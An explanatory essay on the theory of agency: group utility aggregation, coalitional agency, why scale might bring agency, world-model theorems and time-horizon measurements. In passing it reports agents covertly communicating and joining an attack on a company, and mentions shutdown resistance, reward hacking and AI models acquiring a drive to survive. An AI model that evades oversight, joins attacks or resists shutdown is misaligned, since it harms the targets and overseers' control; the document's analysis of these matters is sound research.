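People often predict what a company will do by asking what the company wants, although it consists of employees who want different things. This works only if the group combines its members' beliefs and goals in some consistent way. The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known theorem about how a group can do this. Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, so that if every member likes X at least as much as Y, the group does as well. Then the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

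U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

If two options give every member the same expected utility, unanimity makes the group indifferent between them, so the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. For the group and for each member, the expected utility of a coin toss between two options is the average of the options' expected utilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices, has both properties, and none of the weights in the group's sum is negative.

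Suppose two restaurants, North and South, share a drone for the evening. It can work in the north, in the south or on the streets between them.

| Drone works | North's utility | South's utility |
|---|---|---|
| in the north | 10 | 0 |
| in between | 6 | 6 |
| in the south | 0 | 10 |

With equal weights, the three options score 5, 6 and 5, so the drone works in between. If North's weight rises above 0.6, the drone goes north. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which the restaurants have to settle by bargaining or by some idea of fairness.

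Maximising expected utility also limits what kind of fairness the group can value. If the middle option disappears, a group with equal weights is indifferent between north, south and a coin toss. The restaurants may consider the toss the only fair choice, but a group that strictly preferred it to both alternatives would violate the independence axiom, so it would no longer be an expected-utility maximiser over these outcomes.

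### When the members hold different beliefs

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that Harsanyi's formula no longer works if the members disagree about probabilities. Suppose North thinks the chance of rain this evening is 0.9 and South thinks it is 0.3. Rain doesn't affect the utilities in the table. With equal weights, the drone works in between and each restaurant gets 6.

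The restaurants can do better by agreeing that the drone will go north if it rains and south if it doesn't. North then expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, and South expects 0.7 × 10 = 7. No drone with fixed weights can match this, because whatever the weights are, at least one restaurant expects 6 or less.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives the general rule for Pareto-optimal policies, those that leave no Pareto improvement for the members. After an observation o, such a policy chooses the action a that maximises

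w₁P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o, a]

The rule estimates how good an action is for each member using that member's own beliefs. It also multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had given to the agent's observation. If both restaurants start with a weight of 0.5 and it rains, the products are 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so going north scores 7.5 and working in between scores 6. If it stays dry, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875, and the drone goes south.

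The weights change as they would under Bayes's rule, but they determine how much the drone favors each owner's goals as well as how much it relies on each owner's forecasts. In effect, the owners have bet on the rain, and the one with the better forecast gains influence over the drone. If they had agreed about the rain, the weights would have stayed equal, as in Harsanyi's formula.

Critch shows that we can still describe the drone as a single expected-utility maximiser, but with strange beliefs. It acts as if there were two possible worlds, one where North is right about the weather and has the correct utility function, and one where South is right about both. Rain is evidence for the first world. Neither restaurant believes anything like this, so the pair counts as one agent only if we accept a world model that ties facts to values.

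The rule assumes that the restaurants know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If South suspected that North had seen a better forecast, it should want to see that forecast before betting. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, since a drone that ignored South completely would satisfy it. Critch leaves several problems open, including how to stop members from lying about their beliefs and goals to get better terms. Enforcement is also a problem, because once it rains, South gets nothing from the arrangement and would like to cancel it.

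### Committees whose members can veto

The alignment researcher John Wentworth once proposed a different model, in which a group changes course only if no member objects. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he later wrote with a co-author, illustrates the model with two people, John and David, who share a pizza.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
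| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

The committee will swap mushroom for pepperoni, since both members prefer pepperoni. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni or mushroom. The committee therefore has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. These are gaps in its preferences rather than indifference, because if it were indifferent between anchovy and each of the others, it would also be indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, and it prefers pepperoni. It still can't be money-pumped, because every swap it accepts makes both members better off.

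Wentworth thought financial markets worked like a committee whose members each have a veto, since each trader can refuse a trade. He concluded that a system could avoid exploitation without having a utility function, and that such a committee was a natural way to model it. *Why Not Subagents?* retracts part of this. The committee avoids exploitation, but its members could each do better by signing a contract.

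This example uses invented numbers to show how the contract works. On 20% of evenings, the pair has a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for an anchovy one. On the other 80%, they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With vetoes, they always keep what they have, so John's expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 and David's is 2.6. If both gave up their vetoes, John's would rise to 2.6, but David's would fall to 2.2 because he would get anchovy much less often.

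They can fix this with a random draw when they sign. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/4. Anchovy is then as likely as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. John now expects 1.4 and David 2.8, so both gain 0.2.

A single utility function also fits the pair's choices after the draw. If David has given up his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. If he has kept it, we can rank pepperoni and anchovy equally and put mushroom below them. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that members of any committee with gaps like these have an incentive to keep making contracts until one utility function describes the group.

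This would be a problem for Thornley's proposal that incomplete preferences could help make AI systems that don't resist shutdown. A system that completed its preferences might lose that safeguard.

The argument has some weak points, several of which *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges. It assumes that the members think about the long run when they sign the contract but ignore it when they vote on each trade. That could happen if a designer, or the training process, sets the preferences in advance, but farsighted members might not need the contract. The members must also agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find odds that suit them both.

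Thornley objects that the argument covers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. His own rule against money pumps avoids dominated strategies while leaving preferences incomplete. Contracts may also be expensive, or fail because members hide what they want. So the argument shows why some committees would become utility maximisers, but not that every agent with incomplete preferences would.

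### One theory for parts and wholes

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, wants a "scale-free" theory of agency, meaning a single theory that applies to a part of a person's mind, a whole person, a company and a country. "Scale" here does not refer to the size of an AI model.

*Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) calls a group a superagent if the intentional stance is useful for predicting both the group and its members. A company usually qualifies, while a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't. Kulveit similarly wants a mathematical theory that represents agents at every level with the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not be enough, because a contract is not an agent.

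The theory should also cover conflicts between levels, as when a company wants more loyal employees or becomes more of an agent by making its employees less agentic. Kulveit hopes it could even define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its parts. He compares the subject to strategy before game theory, when people knew a lot about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for them.

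A reviewer of Kulveit's proposal suggests a simple test for whether a decision shows intent. A decision passes if some set of beliefs and some utility function over outcomes would make it the only best decision. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player's decision passes the test, because she might want the coins to match and believe that the other player can foresee and avoid any side she chooses. Tossing would then be her best option.

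A group of agents doesn't always count as one agent on this test. If two players each toss a coin, all four outcomes are equally likely, and no utility function ranks that above picking the best outcome, so the pair's joint decision fails the test. If each player shows a fixed side, the joint decision passes.

Ngo's own approach, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. He thinks Harsanyi's weighted sum is too rigid for this. Once North and South have merged into one utility function, nothing protects the restaurant with the lower weight. The merged agent also has to ask the members for their utilities, and the members can lie.

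Ngo therefore expects members to agree on a procedure that gives nobody a reason to cheat, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. In a more complex agent, members might form beliefs through a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out their plans, and vote on values. He sees Critch's shifting weights as a sign that bargaining naturally leads to something like a prediction market. He also suspects that active inference, modified to handle conflicts between goals, would lead to a similar design. He describes all of these ideas as tentative.

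One could reply that the coalition would still be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If the members share the same beliefs and bargain without waste, they will choose a Pareto-optimal policy, and every such policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargaining, but he is concerned with cases it leaves out, where members exaggerate their needs or break the agreement once they see that they have lost.

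Wyeth, who defends AIXI as a standard for agents, objects more broadly that if every agent consists of agents, the definition never reaches a bottom level. Wyeth also points out that a simple chess engine has a search procedure and a fixed way to score positions, but no part that resembles a negotiating member. Ngo replies that the division stops at agents with very narrow tasks. An agent that only picks up a cup plans about a second ahead, so it matters little whether we call it a planner or a habit.

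Wyeth also doubts that coalitions last. Members might pick a leader at random, and the group would then maximise that leader's expected utility. Ngo answers that members usually gain more by compromising. In the restaurant example, a random leader gives each side 5 on average, while working in between gives each 6. He concedes that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes do, but expects those that survive to do better.

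The most serious objection is that coalitions add nothing to the usual model of beliefs and goals. Wyeth gives the example of the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that looks and acts like one jellyfish. When members cooperate this closely, an observer can predict what the whole will do without thinking about the parts. If a coalition is useful because it approximates an expected-utility maximiser, then Ngo's theory describes only how some agents work internally.

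Ngo agrees that coalitions and AIXI-like agents would behave alike in the limit of perfect planning, but he puts that limit far beyond even superintelligent systems. Until then, an agent needs to combine parts that don't share concepts. One part may invent a clever plan, while another knows from experience that such plans fail but can't find the flaw. He adds that nobody has defined what it means to be "approximately" an agent with beliefs and goals while still learning new concepts.

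Wyeth has since become less confident that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, though he remains unconvinced by coalitional agency. His criticism will be hard to answer until coalitional agency predicts some behavior that the usual model doesn't. Ngo admits that the theory needs much more mathematics.

### When every member gains by joining

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) provides some of this mathematics. It represents an agent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes. As in active inference, the agent favors outcomes to which it gives high probability, and its utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o).

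To combine several agents, they add these utilities with weights βᵢ that sum to 1, then turn the result back into a distribution. This is called logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The group is then the same kind of object as its members, as Kulveit wanted. A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

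Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

Equivalently, the member's utility must have positive covariance with the ratio P(o)/Pᵢ(o) when we draw outcomes from Pᵢ. This means pooling must, on the whole, move probability towards outcomes the member likes.

Suppose two members both strongly favor delivering a pizza to the customer's yard but disagree about the second-best option. The table compares equal-weight logarithmic pooling with a simple average of their distributions.

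| | Yard | Neighbour's porch | Back to the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second member | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first member's expected utility rises from −0.375 under its own distribution to −0.360 under the logarithmic pool. By symmetry, the second member gains just as much. Under the pool, each member gets less of its favorite fallback but more of the yard.

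With the simple average, the first member's expected utility falls to −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. Averaging amounts to picking a member at random and letting that member decide, so each member risks having someone with very different preferences make the decision.

Logarithmic pooling doesn't always help either. If the members' distributions were 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, each member's expected utility would fall from about −0.94 to −1.10. For some groups, no choice of positive weights lets everyone gain.

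When there are only two outcomes, A and B, two members who disagree can't both gain. Suppose the first gives A a higher probability than the second does. The pooled probability of A lies between theirs, so it is lower than the first member's and higher than the second's. The first can therefore gain only if it favors B, and the second only if it favors A. But then the second would give A the higher probability, which contradicts the assumption. With three or more outcomes, members can compromise where they disagree and get more of what they both want.

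Lee and colleagues also use their model to study the "Waluigi effect", in which strengthening a language model's helpful persona also strengthens a hostile opposite. They prove that, for small changes within their model, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the helpful one.

It is less clear that the distributions in this theory are agents. Expecting an outcome is different from wanting it, since a forecaster can predict a storm without wanting one. Lee and colleagues justify their choice of utility by pointing out that training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the correct text. But this reward applies to the whole network, and its parts need not have the same goal. Many networks also compute their output by adding up scores and converting them into probabilities, so we can describe them as logarithmic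 pools whether or not anything inside them pursues a goal. We can use the theory to determine when a proposed coalition would benefit all its members, but we need other evidence that the members exist.

Large groups of AI agents raise the same difficulty. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and about 700 joined the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that many instances can adopt one goal and divide the work. But separate agents with similar tasks and a shared message board could do the same without forming a composite agent with its own beliefs and goals.

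## Why greater scale is expected to bring greater agency

Many people who work on AI safety expect AI systems to become more like the agents of decision theory as they become larger and more capable. A chess engine seems more agentic than a thermostat, and a person more agentic than a chess engine, but we can't predict how agentic a larger AI system will be without knowing what we are measuring. Researchers have proposed several formal tests of agency, and each gives a different result for the thermostat.

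### Whether a goal predicts better than a mechanism

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts a system from its construction and the laws of physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between the two into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that gives an output for each history of inputs. An agent is a utility function together with a policy that usually takes the best action for it. Each possible device and each possible agent gets a prior weight, and shorter descriptions can get larger weights. Let M_d be the average probability that the devices give to the observed behavior, and M_g the average probability that the agents give to it. If "device" and "agent" start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

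P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so the physical description is better. The thermostat is again a borderline case. "Start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short and make the same predictions. If each description takes 20 bits, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 1/2, and more observation doesn't change it.

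Orseau and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Its policy network plays at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at go" is very short. If a goal predicts just as well as a mechanism and takes 10 fewer bits to describe, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of "agent". A system can therefore pass this test even if it only reacts to the current position.

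Having more parameters doesn't by itself make a network more of an agent. If a large network's parameters are random, no short goal predicts what it will do.

The result also depends on how we count the length of a description. An agent's description only has to state the goal, because the observer's work in finding the best actions isn't counted. But a mechanical description can include a general planning program, so it never needs to be longer than the goal plus that program. If only length counts, this limits how strong the evidence for agency can be. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing mechanical descriptions for computing time. Almost everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest a compensating penalty on goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tried the method only in small grid worlds, where a triangle moves among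 four colored balloons and the observer must decide whether it is heading for one of them or just reacting to whatever is in front of it.

### Whether behavior adapts to new consequences

In 2023 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed testing for agency by considering what a system would do if its actions had different effects. An agent acts because of the consequences, so it would act differently if it knew the consequences had changed. For example, a drone that lands to deliver a pizza would not land if it learned that what looked like a lawn was a painted road.

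Levine applies this test to the thermostat by connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it running and fails the test. But an engineer who heard about the swap would reverse the switch, so the thermostat and the engineer would pass as one system.

A trained AI network with fixed parameters may keep pressing a button that no longer works, even though running the training process again would produce a network that presses a different one. A larger network would be more of an agent in its own right only if it could adapt without retraining.

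### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can avoid choices like this one. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on an assumption that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call a set of these assumptions a frame.

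We could draw the thermostat's boundary to include the heater or leave it out. Whether the thermostat is the source of the switching depends on which causes we put in our model, and Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own test. Even a broken thermostat fits some trivial goal, as does the robot that twitches at random, so we also need a principle that rules such goals out. A working thermostat looks adaptive because its output changes with the temperature, but we could equally call it fixed because it always follows the same rule.

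The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof for later. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) reaches a similar view mathematically. It finds that there are usually many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and it casts doubt on whether we can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

Agency depends on a frame, as speed does, but we can still compare two systems if we use the same frame for both. For example, we can say which of two cars is faster if we measure both from the roadside. Anyone who claims that a larger language model is more of an agent than a smaller one has to draw the boundary in the same place for both, whether around the network alone or around the network together with its tools and the program that runs it.

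### Long tasks and persistence

One argument that scale will bring agency starts from the tasks that developers use for training:

1. Training keeps the changes that raise a system's score on its tasks.
2. As systems become more capable, developers train them on longer and harder tasks.
3. A system can't do well on such tasks unless it plans, sticks to its aim and tries again when something fails.
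4. More capable systems will therefore plan more and persist more.

Arithmetic supports the third premise. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish 37% of hundred-step tasks. If it notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, it will finish 90%. On a one-step task, the same ability raises its success rate only from 99% to 99.9%, so training on short tasks does little to develop this ability. As Levine notes, the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, while later systems browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects.

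"Scale" here mostly means training compute, especially the compute developers use to train models on long tasks. The number of parameters matters only because a larger network may be able to learn policies that a smaller one can't.

AlphaGo's policy network complicates the third premise. A game of go takes many moves, yet the network plays well without looking ahead, because it learned in training to choose the moves that good planning would find. This makes no difference to Orseau's test, but it may matter for Kenton's, since a system that relies on learned reactions could fail when its actions start to have different effects, while a planner could work out what to do instead. Training on long tasks could therefore produce systems whose behavior can be predicted well by assuming they have a goal, but that don't adapt when the effects of their actions change.

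The persistence can also come from outside the network. An ordinary program can keep a list of unfinished steps, check each result and call the network again after a failure, so the network only has to be good at single steps.

Even if training makes a network persistent, its persistence may end with the task. A drone trained on hour-long deliveries might try every route to the customer's door and then sit idle until the next order, because its training penalised giving up within the hour but never rewarded pursuing anything afterwards. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect systems that persist at the tasks people assign them, but a weaker reason to expect systems with lasting aims of their own.

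Lasting aims might instead come from imitation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that language models first learn by imitating human text. A model could pick up human goals that way, including the wish to survive, without any training on long tasks.

### Competition between agents and advisers

The writer Gwern Branwen made another argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only gives information, and people decide what to do with it. In outline, he argues that such systems will lose out:

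1. A system that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than one whose suggestions a person must approve and carry out.
2. A system that can choose what to look up, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will also learn more and give better answers.
3. Organisations that use agents will therefore outperform those that use equally advanced tools.
4. So developers will turn their most capable systems into agents.

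This argument relies on selection, like the argument that competition favors coherent preferences, but here the selection acts on people's decisions about what to build and use. Levine describes a trading bot that outperforms human traders, although even its creators can't explain its profits. Traders who won't delegate to such bots eventually lose out to those who will. Bengio and colleagues would like to change course, but they agree that the leading AI companies now focus on agents.

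The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a system can choose tests well without acting on its own. Suppose one of the 1,000 streets on a drone firm's map has the wrong label, and a test flight can show whether the error is in any chosen group of streets. Checking streets one at a time in random order takes about 500 flights on average. An agent that uses each result to choose the next group can halve the possibilities every time, so it needs only 10 flights. But the firm could also ask a question-answering system which group to test next, and then send the drone itself. This would also take 10 flights, with an employee making the decision before each one. The savings in flights come from the choice of tests, which both systems can make. Bengio and colleagues similarly think probabilistic predictions can guide the design of scientific experiments without an agent trained by reinforcement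 learning.

The remaining consideration is speed, since human approval takes time. Ten one-minute approvals would hardly matter to the drone firm, but nobody can approve a thousand trades a second. Where a mistake could kill someone, the owner may accept the delay, or a regulator may insist on it. Competition should therefore push much harder towards agents in some industries than in others. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report that even extremely advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, with no general agent among them.

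If the argument is right, scale matters because it makes agents more profitable. A network becomes an agent when a developer decides it is now good enough to trust with control, not simply because it has grown.

### Competence and world models

The last argument concerns what a capable system has to know:

1. A system can't achieve many different goals, or cope with many changes to its surroundings, unless it has learned an accurate world model.
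2. Larger systems with more training achieve more goals and cope with more changes.
3. An accurate world model also makes it possible to pursue goals that never came up in training.
4. Greater scale therefore brings systems closer to being general agents.

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. In the theorems behind the first premise, it means a set of probabilities that can be used to predict what will happen after an action or a change in the environment.

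*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision and whose utility function we know. The agent's environment consists of variables, some of which cause others. An experimenter can intervene by fixing a variable, changing its value according to a rule that ignores the other variables, or hiding an observation from the agent. The experimenter can also choose between interventions at random. The agent knows which intervention, or which random mixture of interventions, it faces.

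Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, if the agent chooses optimally under every such intervention, its choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If its expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also confirm the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under all these interventions.

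The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a dog is more often in the customer's yard when the gate is open. The drone earns 10 for landing when the dog is away, −20 for landing when it is there, and 0 for flying home. Let p be the probability that the dog is in the yard if someone props the gate open. The experimenter announces that with probability q she will prop the gate open and leave the dog to itself, and that otherwise she will keep the dog indoors. The expected reward for landing is

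q(10 − 30p) + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 30pq

An optimal drone lands when this is above zero and flies home when it is below, so it switches at q = 1/(3p). If the experimenter gradually raises q and the drone stops landing at 0.5, then p is 2/3.

She then repeats the experiment with the gate held shut. She leaves the dog to itself with probability q and otherwise puts it in the yard. If the drone starts landing once q reaches 0.75, a similar equation gives a probability of 1/9 that the dog is in the yard. The probability is 1/9 with the gate held shut and 2/3 with it propped open, so the gate must affect the dog. If the gate tended to be open when the dog was in the yard only because the dog pushed it open, propping it open would make no difference.

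A drone that is only nearly optimal may switch slightly too early or too late, so its choices give a range for p rather than an exact value, and weak causal links can be missed. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that its utility depends on, which excludes most control problems, such as steering a drone. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these problems.

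Their theorem also implies a limit to scale, because an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. A million photographs of dogs and open gates may not reveal which causes which, and a larger network trained on the same photographs has no more information to work with.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The agent's actions now change the state of the environment. There are finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a place and then taking some action there, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent may be imperfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ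 times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The theorem says that the agent's policy alone determines P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a fixed δ, the error is of order 1/√n. The result holds even for agents that usually fail. For example, if an agent achieves its goals only a tenth as often as it could, δ is 0.9. When P is 0.8, the error is at most 0.18 for goals with 101 steps and 0.018 for goals with 10,001.

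This proof also uses switching points. Suppose the drone's landings on a windy roof succeed with probability 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know this. She tells the drone to try ten times and to aim either for at most r successes or for more than r. It can't control how many landings succeed, but its first action has to show which goal it has chosen. An optimal drone chooses "more than 6" when r is 6, because that has a 65% chance, and switches to "at most 7" when r is 7, because that has a 62% chance. From the switch, the experimenter can infer that the probability of a successful landing is about 0.7. With 1,000 attempts the drone would switch at about 700, which gives the probability to within roughly 0.001. For an optimal agent, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts.

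An imperfect drone has more freedom, because it can pick the worse goal when the two have similar chances and still meet the required standard. If δ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 attempts, this holds for every r from about 694 to 706. The width of this range is proportional to the usual random variation in the number of successes, which grows with the square root of the number of attempts. With 100 times as many attempts, the range is only 10 times as wide, so the error in P falls to a tenth, which gives the rate of 1/√n.

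World models become necessary only when goals have several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach with its next action, even if its policy reveals nothing about how probable each outcome of an action is. A drone choosing the better of two rooftops needs to know which is better, but not how good either one is. This result strengthens the case that long tasks change what training produces.

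Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more experience, the agents managed goals with more steps, and the average error of the recovered model fell at about the predicted rate. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that are less general.

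An agent can handle new goals with less knowledge than it needs to handle a changed environment. A drone with many goals in a single yard may need to know only that dogs and open gates tend to occur together. If people start propping the gate open, the drone also needs to know which one causes the other.

### Why a world model is not yet an agent

These theorems are about what information a policy contains. An experimenter could recover the same world model from the switching points in a gigantic table that lists the right action for every goal and history, although the table never plans anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

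The bigger gap is that the argument needs the converse of these theorems. They show that a system that already pursues goals successfully has a world model. To get from scale to agency, we would need to show that a system with a world model will pursue goals. An atlas, for example, contains the information needed to plan a trip to any city, but it doesn't pursue any goal. Even the agent in the 2025 theorem has no goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies one each time.

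A defender of the argument can reply that turning a good world model into an agent takes very little extra work. A short program could use the model to predict what would happen after each available action, compare the predictions with some goal, and carry out the best action. I think this reply is right about the third premise, but it changes the conclusion. Scale may make agents easy for anyone to build, but whether a system becomes an agent then depends on whether someone writes the short program.

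### Prediction without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose developing very capable AI without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts, a world model that comes up with theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, including on how to build more advanced AI safely, and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before a drone landed, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the landing would hurt someone, and the drone could land only if that probability was below a limit that people had set.

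Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should make such a system safer. Its training objective has a single best solution, the right probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. By contrast, a drone trained to maximise a reward might use extra computing power to find ways of collecting the reward without delivering anything. If Bengio and colleagues are right, computing power, one kind of scale, can increase without bringing agency. However, their claim is about the ideal solution, which any real network will only approximate.

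A predictor can also affect what it predicts. A published election forecast may change how people vote, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. To address this, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world, and asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or can't influence events.

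Neither remedy controls what people do with the answers. If a laboratory always runs whichever experiment the Scientist AI ranks highest, the laboratory and the AI together may behave much like an agent, even if the AI alone does not. The proposal shows that a design can separate knowledge from goals, but the commercial reasons for combining them remain.

### Size and design

Developers can change how agentic a system is without changing its size. Bengio and colleagues mention several ways to reduce its agency, such as limiting its knowledge to one field, restricting the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. To increase its agency, a developer can add tools, a memory, and a program that keeps calling the network until the task is finished.

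A chatbot and a coding agent could therefore have the same parameters. When a command fails, the coding agent receives the error message and tries something else, while the chatbot may never get feedback on whether its advice worked. Kenton's test could give very different results for the two if we apply it to each whole system, but the same result if we apply it only to the network.

The effect of size is hard to isolate because a company's largest model may also be the one with the most training on long tasks and the best tools. If it behaves more like an agent than a smaller model does, any of these differences could be the reason. A fair test of size would have to compare models of different sizes that had the same kind of training and ran inside the same program with the same tools.

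## Whether larger AI models behave more like agents

Few experiments come close to that standard. Researchers have measured four quantities related to agency: the length of the tasks a model can finish, the coherence of its preferences, the consistency of its errors, and how fully it uses its abilities to pursue a goal. They have mostly compared models that differ in many ways besides size.

### How long a task a model can finish

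The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should be expected to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a human expert needs.

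A model with a 50% horizon of five hours fails about half the time on five-hour tasks, so that horizon doesn't mean it can be trusted with them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. A logistic curve through these two points puts the model's chance of finishing a one-hour task at about 71%.

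*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. That is at the upper edge of the range METR's tasks cover, where METR warns that measurements are noisy. The older estimates are steadier, since most of the results stayed within the earlier confidence intervals when METR (2026) re-estimated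 14 models with a new set of tasks.

The chart compares models from several companies by release date, so the trend doesn't show how much size contributes. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of size, because it applies one training approach to models with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on research tasks that require searching for information was 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9%. However, the largest model has a different design that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. It also beat two much larger models from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2, so training mattered as well.

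Time horizons measure capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles its horizon, even if nothing else about the model changes. Longer horizons support the claim that AI systems are getting better at persisting with assigned tasks. They don't show whether a system has aims of its own, or whether it failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it gave up too soon.

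The tasks are also narrow. METR notes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all of them involved software engineering or research, and Lee adds that they are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reports that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have under METR's trend.

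### Whether preferences fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a property closer to the theory of ideal agents. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation to allow for inconsistent answers, and checked how well the utilities predicted choices that they had not used in the fitting.

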